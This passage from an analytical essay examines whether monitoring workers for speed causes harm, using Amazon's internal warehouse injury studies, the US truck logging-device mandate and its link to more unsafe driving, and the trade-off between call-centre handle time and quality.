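But Amazon also gave everyone unlimited unpaid time off from early March until 1 May, and the pandemic had begun. Some people stayed home, customers ordered different things, and workers with minor injuries may have avoided crowded first-aid rooms. Austin Nichols, an economist at Amazon, later testified that the team had failed to control for confounding factors. He rejected its conclusion that the pause had lowered the injury rate.

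Injury rates at Amazon's Kent warehouse provide a rough check. In 2019 the site recorded 13.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers that were serious enough to need time off, lighter duties or a transfer. The rate fell to 10.5 in 2020. It was the same in 2021, even though Amazon had resumed speed-related discipline in October 2020 and kept it in force all through that year. If the pause in discipline had been the main reason for the fall, the rate should have gone back up. Evidence from one warehouse is not conclusive, and the new discipline was milder at first, with write-ups for the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. The company has since returned to 5%.

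The findings on time off are similarly ambiguous. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours of flexible time was associated with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury. The team also predicted that cutting the unpaid time-off allowance from 40 hours to 26 would raise injury reports by 25%. Rest may well prevent injuries. But sore workers with hours left may also go home without reporting an injury, while workers with bad backs may have already used up their hours because of the pain. An Amazon document suggested another explanation, that people with low balances are prone to injury whatever job they do.

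The team asked to keep the pause in discipline and to try more flexible time off at selected sites. Senior managers rejected both ideas and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity. The team then calculated that pickers could handle 341 items an hour, up from 282, before injuries rose, provided that Amazon staffed its warehouses fully, increased unpaid time off by more than 600% and issued many more write-ups. The last condition is hard to reconcile with the finding that write-ups double the risk of injury. This suggests the team's model was a poor guide to what would happen if Amazon changed one of the variables.

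The job-rotation pilot may be the most useful part of Soteria because it tested a change to the work. Between April and June 2021, a warehouse in Washington State moved pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of their shift. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50% among the workers who rotated. Their average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. A single warehouse has few injuries in three months, so luck could explain much of the fall. If the result held elsewhere, it would mean that the tradeoff between pace and injury depends on how the job is arranged. Pickers who spend part of the day on another job repeat the harmful movement less often and can still work fast.

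### The limit of 1,940 picks

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, dates from about 2021 and covered robotic warehouses. It estimated that the risk from load on a picker's lower back passed the recommended level between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, and proposed the higher figure as a limit. With an hour's break, that limit comes to about 216 picks an hour. Pickers were averaging 2,398 a shift, or 266 an hour, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000 a shift.

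The project's report estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1% reduction, so the estimate seems to assume that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. The same report estimated that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, removing 458 picks would lower the risk by only 3% or 4%. Both estimates imply that fewer picks would reduce injuries, but the size of the reduction matters to a manager deciding whether to give up a fifth of the picking rate.

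Amazon's screens already offered workers a 30-second break every hour for stretching or breathing exercises. According to an internal document, these breaks had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders. They total about five minutes a shift, which is too little to expect much effect. Elderwand proposed using the same software to stop assigning work to anyone on course to exceed the limit.

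Amazon ran a small preliminary trial and dropped the idea. In its published response to the Senate report, Amazon says the pilot tested whether forced breaks slowed the work and affected musculoskeletal disorders, and that it "showed that the intervention was ineffective". The project's own document had already stated that the sample would be too small to measure any effect on injuries. An Amazon witness later testified that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. The trial is therefore good evidence that the software didn't work, but it can't show whether people who pick less get hurt less, because the software never made them pick less.

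### Do faster workers have fewer injuries?

In 2022 the Soteria team recommended that robots wait 10 to 15 seconds before bringing a new shelf to a picker, which would give her a series of short rests. Amazon asked Core AI, a different group made up of economists, engineers and applied scientists, to check the analysis. Core AI came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

Core AI used data from May 2020 to March 2022 to dispute that speed had a statistically significant causal effect on injuries. It reported that faster workers had fewer injuries, with those averaging 250 units an hour injured at little more than half the rate of those averaging 100. Core AI hypothesized that workers differ in "frailty", their intrinsic likelihood of injury, and that frailer workers also tend to be slower and less skilled.

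The Senate committee's staff treat this as blaming the victims. But people differ in strength, age and technique, and a skilled picker may well move both faster and more safely. Soteria's critics were right to want an analysis that accounted for these differences.

A comparison between workers can't show what happens when one worker speeds up. Suppose Ana picks 250 items an hour and has a 5% chance of injury in a year, while Ben picks 150 and has a 10% chance. The warehouse then raises its target, and both pick 20 more items an hour. Each one's risk rises by a fifth, to 6% for Ana and 12% for Ben. Anyone who compares Ana with Ben, before or after the change, will find that the faster worker is safer, even though the higher target made both more likely to get hurt. The same is true of output in Baker's model of incentive pay, where a measure can identify the best workers and still do harm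 as a target.

Core AI acknowledges much of this in its own report. The team had no data on target rates, and it conceded that people facing a high target might rush and have more injuries for each item they handled. It also couldn't follow individuals over time. It compared each person's speed with injuries on the same day, so it couldn't tell whether people got hurt because they were slow and unskilled or were slow because they were already hurt. Workers who slowed down after an injury would make slow work look more dangerous in Core AI's data. One worker in Pennsylvania told the committee's staff that he used to make 212 picks an hour and could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder.

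A third internal analysis doesn't settle the disagreement between the other two. In 2022 Amazon's Business Intelligence team compared injury and productivity figures going back to 2017. The team found a strong correlation between the two at one type of robotic warehouse and, for reasons it couldn't explain, weak correlations or none at several other types of site. An Amazon witness criticised the analysis for not accounting for factors such as how long people had been in the job.

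Amazon followed Core AI's advice not to run the trial of slower robots. This was a pity, because the trial would have tested the disputed claim directly. Core AI had also suggested experimenting with more paid breaks or more flexible time off, but it soon dropped that idea. Instead, it proposed that workers in their first six months attend a short safety meeting every two weeks, up from once a month. Amazon tried this in 2023 and concluded that musculoskeletal disorders among those workers fell. Harrison and colleagues, by contrast, say that training people how to move has little or no effect on injuries.

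### Amazon's defence and the legal cases

Amazon's broader reply is that if speed caused injuries, the two would have risen together. By its own figures, it delivered faster between 2019 and 2023 while its rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries that made a worker miss at least a day fell by 75%. Critics have to account for these improvements. But Amazon also attributes the faster delivery to keeping goods nearer to customers and cutting out steps in between, not to pushing people harder. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast workers pick items, and the trend can't show whether faster picking is dangerous.

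The company also says that it never used Soteria, which it calls outdated and inaccurate. The committee's staff reply that managers rejected the early recommendations in 2020 because of concerns about productivity, two years before Core AI criticized the methods. This is a fair point about the managers' motives, but it has no bearing on whether the Soteria team was correct.

Washington State's safety regulator, the Department of Labor and Industries, took its case against Amazon over working pace to trial. It had issued four citations at three Amazon warehouses in 2021 and 2022. The last, for Kent, accused the company of a wilful violation. According to the department's *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center*, Amazon already knew of the hazards from the earlier citations and had consistently denied any link between pace and injuries. According to a Bloomberg article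 reproduced by the Strategic Organizing Center, a union-backed group, inspectors needed a court order at Kent because Amazon at first refused to let them put electronic monitors on its workers.

In July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer, who heard the case for the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, dismissed all four citations against Amazon. He found that Amazon had a robust safety programme and that the department had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs, according to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). Amazon told Insurance Journal (2024) that the judge had found too little evidence that the pace of work was hazardous. In October the board declined to review the decision and gave no detailed reasons. The department said it would appeal to a superior court, which could try the case again on the same record,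 so the October order may not be final.

The ruling deserves weight because the judge heard testimony from workers, ergonomists and economists, including on the flaws in Soteria, and each side could question the other's witnesses. The Senate staff had only a few of the internal documents and no such hearing. But the state had to prove that particular jobs at particular warehouses were hazardous, and a regulator can fail to prove that even if a faster pace raises injury rates across the company.

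The federal case ended without a ruling on pace. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began investigating ten Amazon sites in 2022, and trials were due to start in January 2025. The two sides settled for $145,000 in December 2024 (ISHN, 2024). OSHA withdrew nine of its ten ergonomic citations, and Amazon accepted the tenth, which concerned handling televisions at an Illinois warehouse.

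The US Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, said the settlement required Amazon to assess ergonomic risks across its facilities and put controls in place to reduce them. But Amazon said the settlement did not require it to adopt new controls. In OSHA's account, summarised by Carrier Management (2024), the measures include adjustable workstations and job rotation, though some sites already had some of them. Job rotation is the measure that did well in the Soteria pilot.

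### Evidence from outside the company

Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto of the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed Amazon warehouse workers in 2023. The Denver Post (2025) reports that 41% said they had been injured while working there, and nearly 70% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. People in pain may be more likely to answer such a survey. The second figure also matters for interpreting Soteria's results. It suggests that many workers use unpaid time off to recover, so a low balance may be a sign that someone is already hurt.

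Comparisons of Amazon's injury rate with other employers' depend on which employers count as similar. The Strategic Organizing Center calculated 6.6 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses, compared with 3.2 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon objects that OSHA has no official category of "serious injury" and that retailers don't have to report warehouse injuries separately from shop injuries. It prefers to compare itself with warehouse employers that have more than 1,000 workers, saying that its buildings in that comparison average 1,400 workers.

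That benchmark is also flawed, because Amazon makes up most of it. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, found that Amazon employs 79% of the people at US warehouses with at least 1,000 workers and accounts for 86% of the injuries there. On those figures, its injury rate is about 1.6 times that of the other large warehouses combined. The group also put Amazon's rate at almost three times Walmart's.

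Workers are probably injured more often at Amazon's warehouses than at similar ones. A faster working pace could explain this, but Amazon also differs from its rivals in its robots, shift length and staff turnover, so comparing companies can't show which of these factors matters.

Research on piece rates covers more than one company. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that workmen on generous piece rates tend to overwork and ruin their health within a few years. Bender, Green and Heywood tested this on survey data from across Europe in "Piece rates and workplace injury" (2012). Workers on piece rates were about five percentage points more likely to report an injury, even after adjusting for hazards and type of job. However, employers may use piece rates more often for work that is dangerous in ways the survey missed. Amazon also mostly punishes slow work rather than rewarding fast work as piece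 rates do, so the effect there may differ in size.

### Warehouse quota laws

Several American states have responded by regulating quotas. California's law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022, and New York, Minnesota and Washington have also passed laws. Washington's law, which dates from July 2024, requires large distribution centres to tell workers about any quota they are expected to meet. The quota must leave time for meals, rest, using the restroom, and fetching tools and safety equipment (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*).

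The supermarket chain Safeway was the first company Washington cited under its warehouse quota law. Inspectors found that its distribution centre in Auburn often tracked workers' breaks and movements to the minute to enforce strict quotas that changed frequently. The fines totalled just over $26,000, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025).

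If too little rest causes injuries, a law like Washington's should reduce them. It does much less to limit pace, because an employer can comply by subtracting the breaks from the shift and demanding the same hourly speed for the remaining time. If injuries didn't fall after such a law, the reason might be that pace is harmless or that workers never slowed down.

Because the laws started at different times, researchers can compare injury rates at large warehouses before and after each law took effect, using similar warehouses in states without a law to account for national trends. They would need to check whether the work slowed and whether reporting changed, since workers who know their rights may report more injuries even while fewer people get hurt.

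### What would settle the question

The cleanest study would vary speed and discipline separately. A company would randomly assign workers either a lower target or the usual one, then suspend write-ups for half of each group. If injuries fell with the lower target whether or not write-ups continued, the problem would be speed; if they fell mainly where write-ups stopped, it would be fear of being written up. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record everyone's earlier injuries, which Core AI couldn't do.

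Such a trial would have to be big. If 10 in every 100 workers are injured in a year, which is close to the rate at Kent, researchers would need about 4,000 workers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% fall. That is the higher of the two estimates from Elderwand. To have the same chance of detecting a 4% fall, they would need nearly 100,000 in each group. Few employers have enough workers for the larger trial, but Amazon has more than 800,000 front-line workers in the United States.

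Amazon could also use records it already has to study whether disciplining slow workers affects injuries. When it wrote up only the slowest 3%, workers just inside the slowest 5% got no warning. Once the threshold went back to 5%, workers with the same rank did, while those just outside the slowest 5% got no warning under either threshold. The two groups pick at almost the same speed, so if the gap between their injury rates widened when the threshold changed, the write-ups would be the likely cause. Ideally, clinicians who don't work for the company would examine both groups, because a worker who has just had a warning may be afraid to report an injury.

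## Watched and unwatched violations among truck drivers

Trucking is easier to study than warehousing, where employers decide what to monitor and keep most of the records to themselves. On 18 December 2017 the US government began requiring electronic logging devices in nearly all long-distance trucks, and it already collected data from millions of roadside inspections. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so researchers could compare drivers who suddenly came under closer watch with drivers for whom little changed.

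### Hours, miles and appointments

Under the rules in force at the time, a freight driver could drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) explains that time off didn't extend the 14 hours, so eating lunch or waiting at a loading dock counted toward them. Drivers could also spend no more than 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight.

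The old paper logbooks were so easy to falsify that some people called them comic books. In surveys, between 40% and 75% of drivers admitted breaking the hours rules, depending on what the researchers counted as a violation. Drivers had a strong motive to break them, because carriers typically pay long-haul drivers by the mile or load. Waiting is mostly unpaid, and by one estimate it costs the average driver $1,300 to $1,500 a year.

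Lisa and Lee Schmitt, a couple who drive together, described a typical problem in FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. They came on duty at 9 a.m. to collect a load of eggs in Minnesota, but a trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m. They had to stop driving by 11 p.m., and their customer in Iowa, six hours away, expected them at 9 the next morning. If traffic had left them half an hour away at 11 p.m., they would have had to park for ten hours and arrive late. Before the devices, they might have driven the extra half-hour and faked the log.

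Pay by the mile doesn't fully explain why strictly enforcing limits on hours would make drivers speed. A driver who gets 60 cents a mile earns an extra $3 for every hour he drives at 70 miles an hour instead of 65, whether he drives for nine hours that day or eleven. A limit on his hours gives him more reason to speed when he has a fixed distance to cover, such as to an appointment or a parking space, or a fixed sum to earn, such as the payment on his truck. Suppose he has 570 miles to go and nine hours left. At 60 miles an hour the trip would take nine and a half hours, so he can either break the hours limit or average just over 63. If a device makes breaking the limit riskier, driving faster becomes more attractive.

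Some drivers predicted this. DiGiacomo (2017), who owned a small carrier, told a congressional committee weeks before the deadline that the devices would force drivers to drive dangerously and cause more accidents. He was campaigning against the mandate and had other objections to it, including its cost, but he made the prediction before anyone had the data.

### Offense displacement

Criminologists have long worried that when the police crack down on one crime, offenders switch to another. In this pattern, called offense displacement, a watched violation falls while an unwatched one rises. For example, a shop that locks up its razor blades may have more batteries stolen.

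This differs from the shift of effort in the multitask model, in which a packer who checks fewer labels does less of the work her employer wants. A driver who speeds to make up for lost hours breaks the law, and he could comply by slowing down. He replaces one violation with another because he still has the same motive for breaking the rules.

The remedy depends on whether the neglected behavior can be measured. An employer who can't measure careful packing may do best to weaken the reward for speed. A regulator facing offense displacement can also monitor the second violation or remove the motive for both. Whether the displacement does harm depends on which violation is more dangerous. For example, the roads may well be safer if tired drivers stop on time but exceed the speed limit by two miles an hour.

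Speeding is "unwatched" only in a relative sense. Police catch speeding drivers whether or not the truck has a logging device, but an officer has to be on the right road at the right time, while the device records every minute the truck moves.

### What happened after December 2017

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, looked for offense displacement in data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. They compared changes at small carriers, which had mostly waited for the mandate, with changes at eight large carriers (seven, according to Lockridge's 2022 *ELD Mandate*) that already had the devices. In this difference-in-differences design, the change at the large carriers is used to estimate what would have happened at the small ones without the mandate, and the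 researchers attribute the remaining difference to the devices.

After the mandate, single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding, changing lanes too often and following too closely, according to a University of Arkansas summary. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large ones, and may have risen.

The researchers gave more detail in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article in the trade magazine MHL News. The table shows their comparisons of 2017 with 2018, before they adjusted for other changes.

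| Type of carrier | Hours violations | Unsafe-driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | Down from 10.6% of inspections to 6.0% | Up 43%, from 248 to 356 | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Down | Up 18.6% | Up by a similar amount |
| Large carriers | Practically unchanged | Up 6.5% | Slightly down, not statistically significant |

Among owner-operators, intentional hours violations, such as keeping a false log or exceeding the daily driving limit, fell in two steps. They fell to 8.0% of inspections during the first few months of the mandate, when enforcement was light, and to 6.0% after 1 April 2018, when inspectors began to impose tougher penalties. This timing is strong evidence that the mandate improved compliance. The rate then levelled off, perhaps because drivers rarely face an inspection. The devices also leave some room for error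 and deceit. *The Impact of Financial and Non-Financial Work Incentives on the Safety Behavior* notes that drivers still report their own non-driving work, and Overdrive reported in October 2026 that some drivers have had a fraudulent provider reset their hours.

The evidence on unsafe driving is less firm. *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019), the first version of the study, put the rise in violations among owner-operators at up to 33%, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Number of Truck Accidents*. The later figure of 26% is still substantial. Violations also cover only the incidents that officers caught, and an extra 108 a week across every owner-operator in the country is a small sample of how people drive.

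### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison assumes that without the mandate, unsafe driving would have changed by about the same proportion at small and large carriers. That may not be true, because freight was booming in early 2018 and spot prices, which customers pay for a single load at short notice, were unusually high. Small carriers depend on such loads more than large ones do. The University of Arkansas's *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices* describes how drivers used to drive more when spot prices were high. The boom could therefore have led small carriers' drivers to drive longer and hurry more, even without a logging device.

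Scott and colleagues tried to account for this with an index of national freight volumes and with registration data on the number of carriers. Neither shows how many miles each kind of carrier drove. The registration data also can't show whether the newcomers the boom attracted were less experienced, which might explain some of the bad driving.

Large carriers may also be a poor stand-in because many fit speed limiters to their trucks. A driver whose truck can't exceed 65 miles an hour won't get many more speeding tickets in a boom, however rushed he is. The comparison group also has only seven or eight companies, so a new safety policy at one or two could noticeably affect the result.

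Inspectors' behaviour may have changed too. The US Department of Transportation says that electronic records take less time to review, which frees officers for other enforcement. If officers used that time to stop more speeding trucks, recorded violations would rise without any change in driving. The extra stops should have affected large carriers as well, so they probably can't explain the whole gap. But small and large carriers may use different roads, so the effect may not have been equal.

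The study also covers only eight months after the mandate, and five months of strict enforcement. The early rush could have been temporary, since drivers may have become better at planning their days and customers may have learned to load trucks faster. The researchers had less than a year of data from before the mandate, so they had little chance to check whether the two groups had been following similar trends. They acknowledged some of this uncertainty, made their data available and asked others to replicate the work.

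The trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), set out the mandate in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). There it forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. Crashes involving trucks killed 4,761 people in 2017, so the forecast was for about half of one per cent fewer deaths. Nobody could detect a change that small in eight months of crash counts, so the absence of a visible fall is weak evidence against the forecast. A real rise of 11.6% would be strong evidence against it, but the researchers say only that crashes at small carriers may have increased.

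Some critics argued that the researchers should have counted only crashes caused by fatigue. Andrew Balthrop, one of the three, replied to Lockridge that such crashes are difficult to measure and are not the only relevant ones, because a hard stop at the end of the day gives drivers a reason to rush. Both points are right, since investigators have no test for tiredness like the one for alcohol, and a count limited to fatigue would miss the crashes that displacement might cause.

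A rough calculation shows how easily the two effects could cancel out. Fatigue was associated with 13% of truck crashes in a large federal study, a figure that *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health* describes as probably too low. If the devices prevented a fifth of those crashes, total crashes would fall by 2.6%, and a 3% rise in all other crashes would offset that reduction.

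The devices may not prevent even that many. An hours limit doesn't guarantee that a driver sleeps well, or stop him driving at 4 a.m., when people are least alert. Scott and colleagues also suggest that drivers who exceeded their hours were especially careful, because a crash while over the legal limit could expose them to serious liability. Lee Schmitt says almost everyone used to go to bed when they were tired. That is plausible, though he has an interest in saying so and people don't always judge their own tiredness well. If the drivers who broke the hours rules chose relatively safe times to do so, stopping them would bring less benefit than one would expect from the number of violations.

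### The case for the devices

The best-known study in favour of the devices came before the mandate. In FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), Virginia Tech researchers compared trucks with and without electronic recorders at 11 carriers between 2008 and 2012, adjusting for carrier, year, route type and other safety equipment. The data covered 15.6 billion miles and 82,943 crashes. They reported that trucks with recorders had 11.7% fewer crashes per mile, 5.1% fewer preventable crashes and 53% fewer driving-related hours violations.

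The detailed results are less encouraging. The researchers found almost no difference in fatigue-related crashes or in the more serious crashes that carriers must record for the government. They blame small samples. That explanation is reasonable for fatigue-related crashes, where the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 22% rise. But there were nearly 9,000 recordable crashes, enough to rule out a reduction of more than about 8%. If recorders had reduced serious crashes by as much as they seemed to reduce crashes overall, the study should have detected it.

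Recorders are supposed to prevent crashes by keeping tired drivers off the road, so fatigue-related crashes should fall most. A benefit mainly in minor collisions suggests that the trucks differed in some other way. Carriers may have put recorders in newer vehicles or given them to better drivers. The researchers had no information about individual drivers, and they excluded a twelfth carrier because it had deliberately fitted recorders to new drivers' trucks. At three of the six carriers that had both kinds of truck, the trucks with recorders had the higher unadjusted crash rate.

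The journal version, *An observational study of the safety benefits of electronic logging devices* (Hickman, Guo and colleagues, 2016), describes a "clear safety benefit". Its abstract reports the reductions but omits the two crash measures that showed no reduction. The study is good evidence that recorders are associated with better compliance, but much weaker evidence that they prevent serious crashes.

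Still, these results and those of Scott and colleagues could both be right. Hickman and colleagues mostly studied large carriers that had chosen to install recorders. Such a carrier can use the data to plan routes, and often keeps spare trailers at customers' sites, so a driver can drop one and leave with another already loaded. An owner-operator with only one trailer has to wait while the warehouse loads it. Recorders could therefore help drivers at large carriers avoid delays, but push owner-operators to drive faster to make up the lost time.

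In a report to Congress, the Department of Transportation said that the mandate had improved compliance but that it couldn't isolate the effect on safety. According to FreightWaves' *DOT*, the department blamed changes to the hours rules in September 2020, exemptions during the pandemic and a new database of drivers who had failed drug and alcohol tests. These are real obstacles, but they don't explain why the department made no firmer estimate for 2018 and 2019, before any of those changes took effect.

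FMCSA figures suggest that some of the improvement in compliance didn't last. FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* reported that the share of inspections that found an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.52% in November 2018. By December 2021 it had risen to about 0.77%. (These rates are much lower than those found by Scott and colleagues, who looked at particular groups of carriers and counted false or missing logs.) The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, but that series begins after the mandate, so it is little help in judging whether the devices caused the increase.

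Devices may also protect drivers from their employers. Drivers told the government that electronic records had stopped dispatchers from pressuring them to break the hours rules, and had reduced mistakes in their pay. A dispatcher can't easily ask for an illegal trip if the truck will record the evidence. But the same record can show the dispatcher that a resting driver still has two legal hours left. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier device rule partly because FMCSA hadn't dealt with the risk that carriers would use the technology to harass drivers.

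The trade group for large truckload carriers defended the mandate in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*. In it, Heller and Sanner argue that the sole goal was compliance, which improved, and that the government should now make the hours rules more flexible. Their description of the goal is hard to accept, since Congress wanted better compliance in order to make roads safer. But their remedy is similar to the one Scott and colleagues suggest. If a driver could pause the 14-hour clock while waiting for a load, he would have less reason to rush afterwards. He would also finish later and perhaps more tired, so this change could also replace one danger with another.

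### Monitoring the driving itself

If drivers respond to logging devices by speeding, carriers could monitor speed as well. Many already do, using cameras and telematics (sensors that report how a vehicle is moving).

In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of giving drivers feedback, following 315 vehicles at two companies for about two years. In one period, a light in the cab warned drivers when they made a harsh manoeuvre. In another, drivers also watched videos of their risky driving with a supervisor, who coached them. With coaching, the odds of risky driving fell to about half of those in a control group, after adjustment. With the light alone, the improvement was not significantly different from the control group's.

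Recording dangerous driving can reduce it, but in this study it did so only when a supervisor discussed the recordings with the driver. The researchers measured risky manoeuvres, not crashes. Their drivers worked in local trucking and in support of oil and gas operations, so the results may not carry over to a driver who is paid by the mile and has an appointment in another state. That driver would still have a financial reason to hurry after being coached.

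Fleet managers say that the effects of safety technology depend largely on how they use it. Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, interviewed 25 managers and sought further comments from drivers. The interviews suggest that video helps when managers use it to coach drivers, because nobody has to argue about what happened. They also suggest that drivers may avoid systems they find intrusive, stop noticing constant alerts, or rely on the technology so much that they become less vigilant. These opinions are informed, but the study has no crash data to test them against.

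Drivers don't always object to monitoring. In *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, a study of truck driver fatigue, 33 participants discussed how monitors and electronic diaries could help with rest and compliance, and none raised privacy concerns. Some valued warnings that a required break was coming up. These warnings give drivers time to look for parking, which could reduce the last-minute rush that a strict time limit encourages.

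Watching more behaviour doesn't remove the motive to cut corners. A driver who can't speed or exceed his hours may skip a safety check, or follow the next truck too closely without a sensor detecting it. Balthrop warned that mandatory speed limiters might also have unintended effects on other people, such as motorists who get angry behind two slow trucks and try to pass them.

Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, tested how Kenyan minibus owners respond when they can see nearly everything their drivers do. They fitted tracking devices to 255 commuter minibuses and randomly chose which owners could see the data on a phone app. A driver typically pays the owner a fixed sum each day and keeps the rest of the fares. The owner pays for repairs, so the driver has a reason to treat the vehicle roughly if doing so brings in more passengers.

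Owners with the app changed the terms they offered drivers. The drivers worked harder and damaged the vehicles less, and the owners' profits rose. An earlier version of the study also found that passenger safety neither worsened nor improved, although the app showed owners detailed information about dangerous driving. It is encouraging that the extra effort didn't come at the expense of safety. But the owners seem to have used the data mainly to solve problems that cost them money, and recording speed does little for passengers if owners have no strong reason to act on it.

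### Pay without monitoring

Both the American and the Kenyan drivers earned more by covering more ground or carrying more people. To measure how much of the dangerous driving comes from pay, researchers need to compare drivers who do similar work under different contracts, with no new device in either group.

*The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared bus drivers in Santiago, Chile. Most of the city's drivers were paid per passenger, while others on similar routes earned a fixed wage. Those paid per passenger had about 67% more accidents per kilometre. They raced rivals to reach waiting passengers.

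Drivers paid by the passenger also provided better service in one respect. Passengers waited roughly 10% longer on the fixed-wage routes, because buses there were more likely to arrive in bunches. A driver paid by the passenger doesn't want to follow closely behind another bus that has just emptied the stops. Some of these drivers paid men at bus stops to tell them when earlier buses had passed. This was a form of monitoring, but the drivers bought it themselves and used it to compete.

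The researchers didn't assign drivers to contracts at random, so the companies or the people who chose each kind of job may have differed in other ways. But the 67% gap is large, and it suggests that pay can cause dangerous driving even without a logging device. American truckers had a reason to hurry long before the 2017 mandate. If the mandate made them drive worse, it probably did so by stopping them from making up lost time by driving past the legal hours limit.

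Carriers could test whether mileage pay is the main cause of speeding by paying some long-haul drivers for all their hours, including waiting time, and keeping others on mileage pay, with the same devices in every truck. If it is, the hourly drivers should speed less. If they speed just as much, appointments and scarce parking are more likely causes, and changing the pay system would not be enough. Hourly pay would also give drivers less reason to finish trips promptly.

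## Call length and service quality in call centres

Call centres record their calls, so unlike warehouses and trucking companies, they can check much of the quality of the work as well as its speed. If monitoring does harm because employers measure only speed, call centres should be able to prevent much of the harm by scoring quality too.

### How handle time and scored calls work together

For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (2026), Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe interviewed 34 workers at BT, the British telecoms company, and at Teleperformance, an outsourcing firm, in Britain and Greece. A BT worker said the company timed his conversations, his paperwork after each call and how long he took to press "ready" for the next one. A Teleperformance worker in Greece said her bonus depended on statistics like these combined with two evaluations a week.

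In principle, handle time and quality scores keep each other in check. An agent who rushes loses points if someone scores the call, and an agent who lingers has a longer handle time. But the phone system times every call, while most centres score only four or five calls per agent a month, according to a 2005 industry estimate in Devasheesh Bhave's *The Invisible Eye?*. If an agent takes 50 calls a day for 20 days, that is at most one call in 200. She doesn't know which calls will be scored, so she may try to do well on all of them, but her manager still gets a much less precise measure of quality than of speed.

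Call scores can be an unreliable measure of an agent's work. At a financial firm that Bhave studied, differences between agents accounted for 14% of the variation in scores, and differences between supervisors for 12%. The other 74% lay between calls by the same agent, perhaps because some calls were harder or some assessors stricter. On those figures, if a manager averages four scored calls for each member of a team, only about 43% of the variation in the averages reflects lasting differences between the agents. In such a case, Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise weakening the incentive on speed, since the employer can't put a strong one on quality.

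Speed can also affect the quality score. The financial firm's checklist included using time efficiently, and quality departments at two other organisations in the same study took handle time into account. An agent who spends fifteen minutes on a hard problem could therefore score poorly on both speed and quality.

Several people told Dencik and colleagues that the demands conflicted. A BT adviser who knew nearly all the procedures by heart still had to follow scripts, which lengthened calls that managers wanted him to keep short. A Teleperformance worker described being told to show more empathy and, at the same time, to speak faster. Another BT worker recalled an older colleague who tended to listen to the customer before starting on the work. His cases took too long, and he "was eventually managed out of the company". The interviews show how the measures can conflict, but they don't establish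 how often this happens, because the researchers found many of the interviewees through unions and personal contacts.

### When a short call makes more work

Suppose that a hypothetical centre's calls last 8 minutes on average and that 80% solve the customer's problem. The other customers ring back, and each repeat call takes as long as the first and is as likely to succeed. The average problem then takes 1.25 calls and 10 minutes of work. Managers now cut the average call to 6 minutes.

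| Average call | Calls that solve the problem | Calls per 1,000 problems | Hours of work per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80% | 1,250 | 167 |
| 6 minutes | 75% | 1,333 | 133 |
| 6 minutes | 60% | 1,667 | 167 |
| 6 minutes | 50% | 2,000 | 200 |

The work per problem is the handle time divided by the share of calls that succeed. Cutting handle time by a quarter therefore saves work only if the success rate falls by less than a quarter, which here means staying above 60%. In the second row, the managers were right to push, because the agents had been wasting time. In the last row, handle time is just as low, but the centre needs 20% more hours than before.

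Some customers don't call back when their problem remains unsolved. Suppose half of them give up after each failed call. With 8-minute calls, the centre would spend an average of 8.9 minutes on each customer and eventually solve 89% of the problems. With 6-minute calls that succeed half the time, it would spend an average of 8 minutes and solve 67%. Handle time and total work would both fall, so a centre that tracks only its workload would count the shorter calls as a success, even though a third of the customers would never get help.

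Repeat calls usually go to whichever agent is free, so in a centre of 100 agents, an agent who hurries would get back about one in a hundred of the extra calls she causes. She therefore has a reason to hurry even when it makes more work for the centre as a whole.

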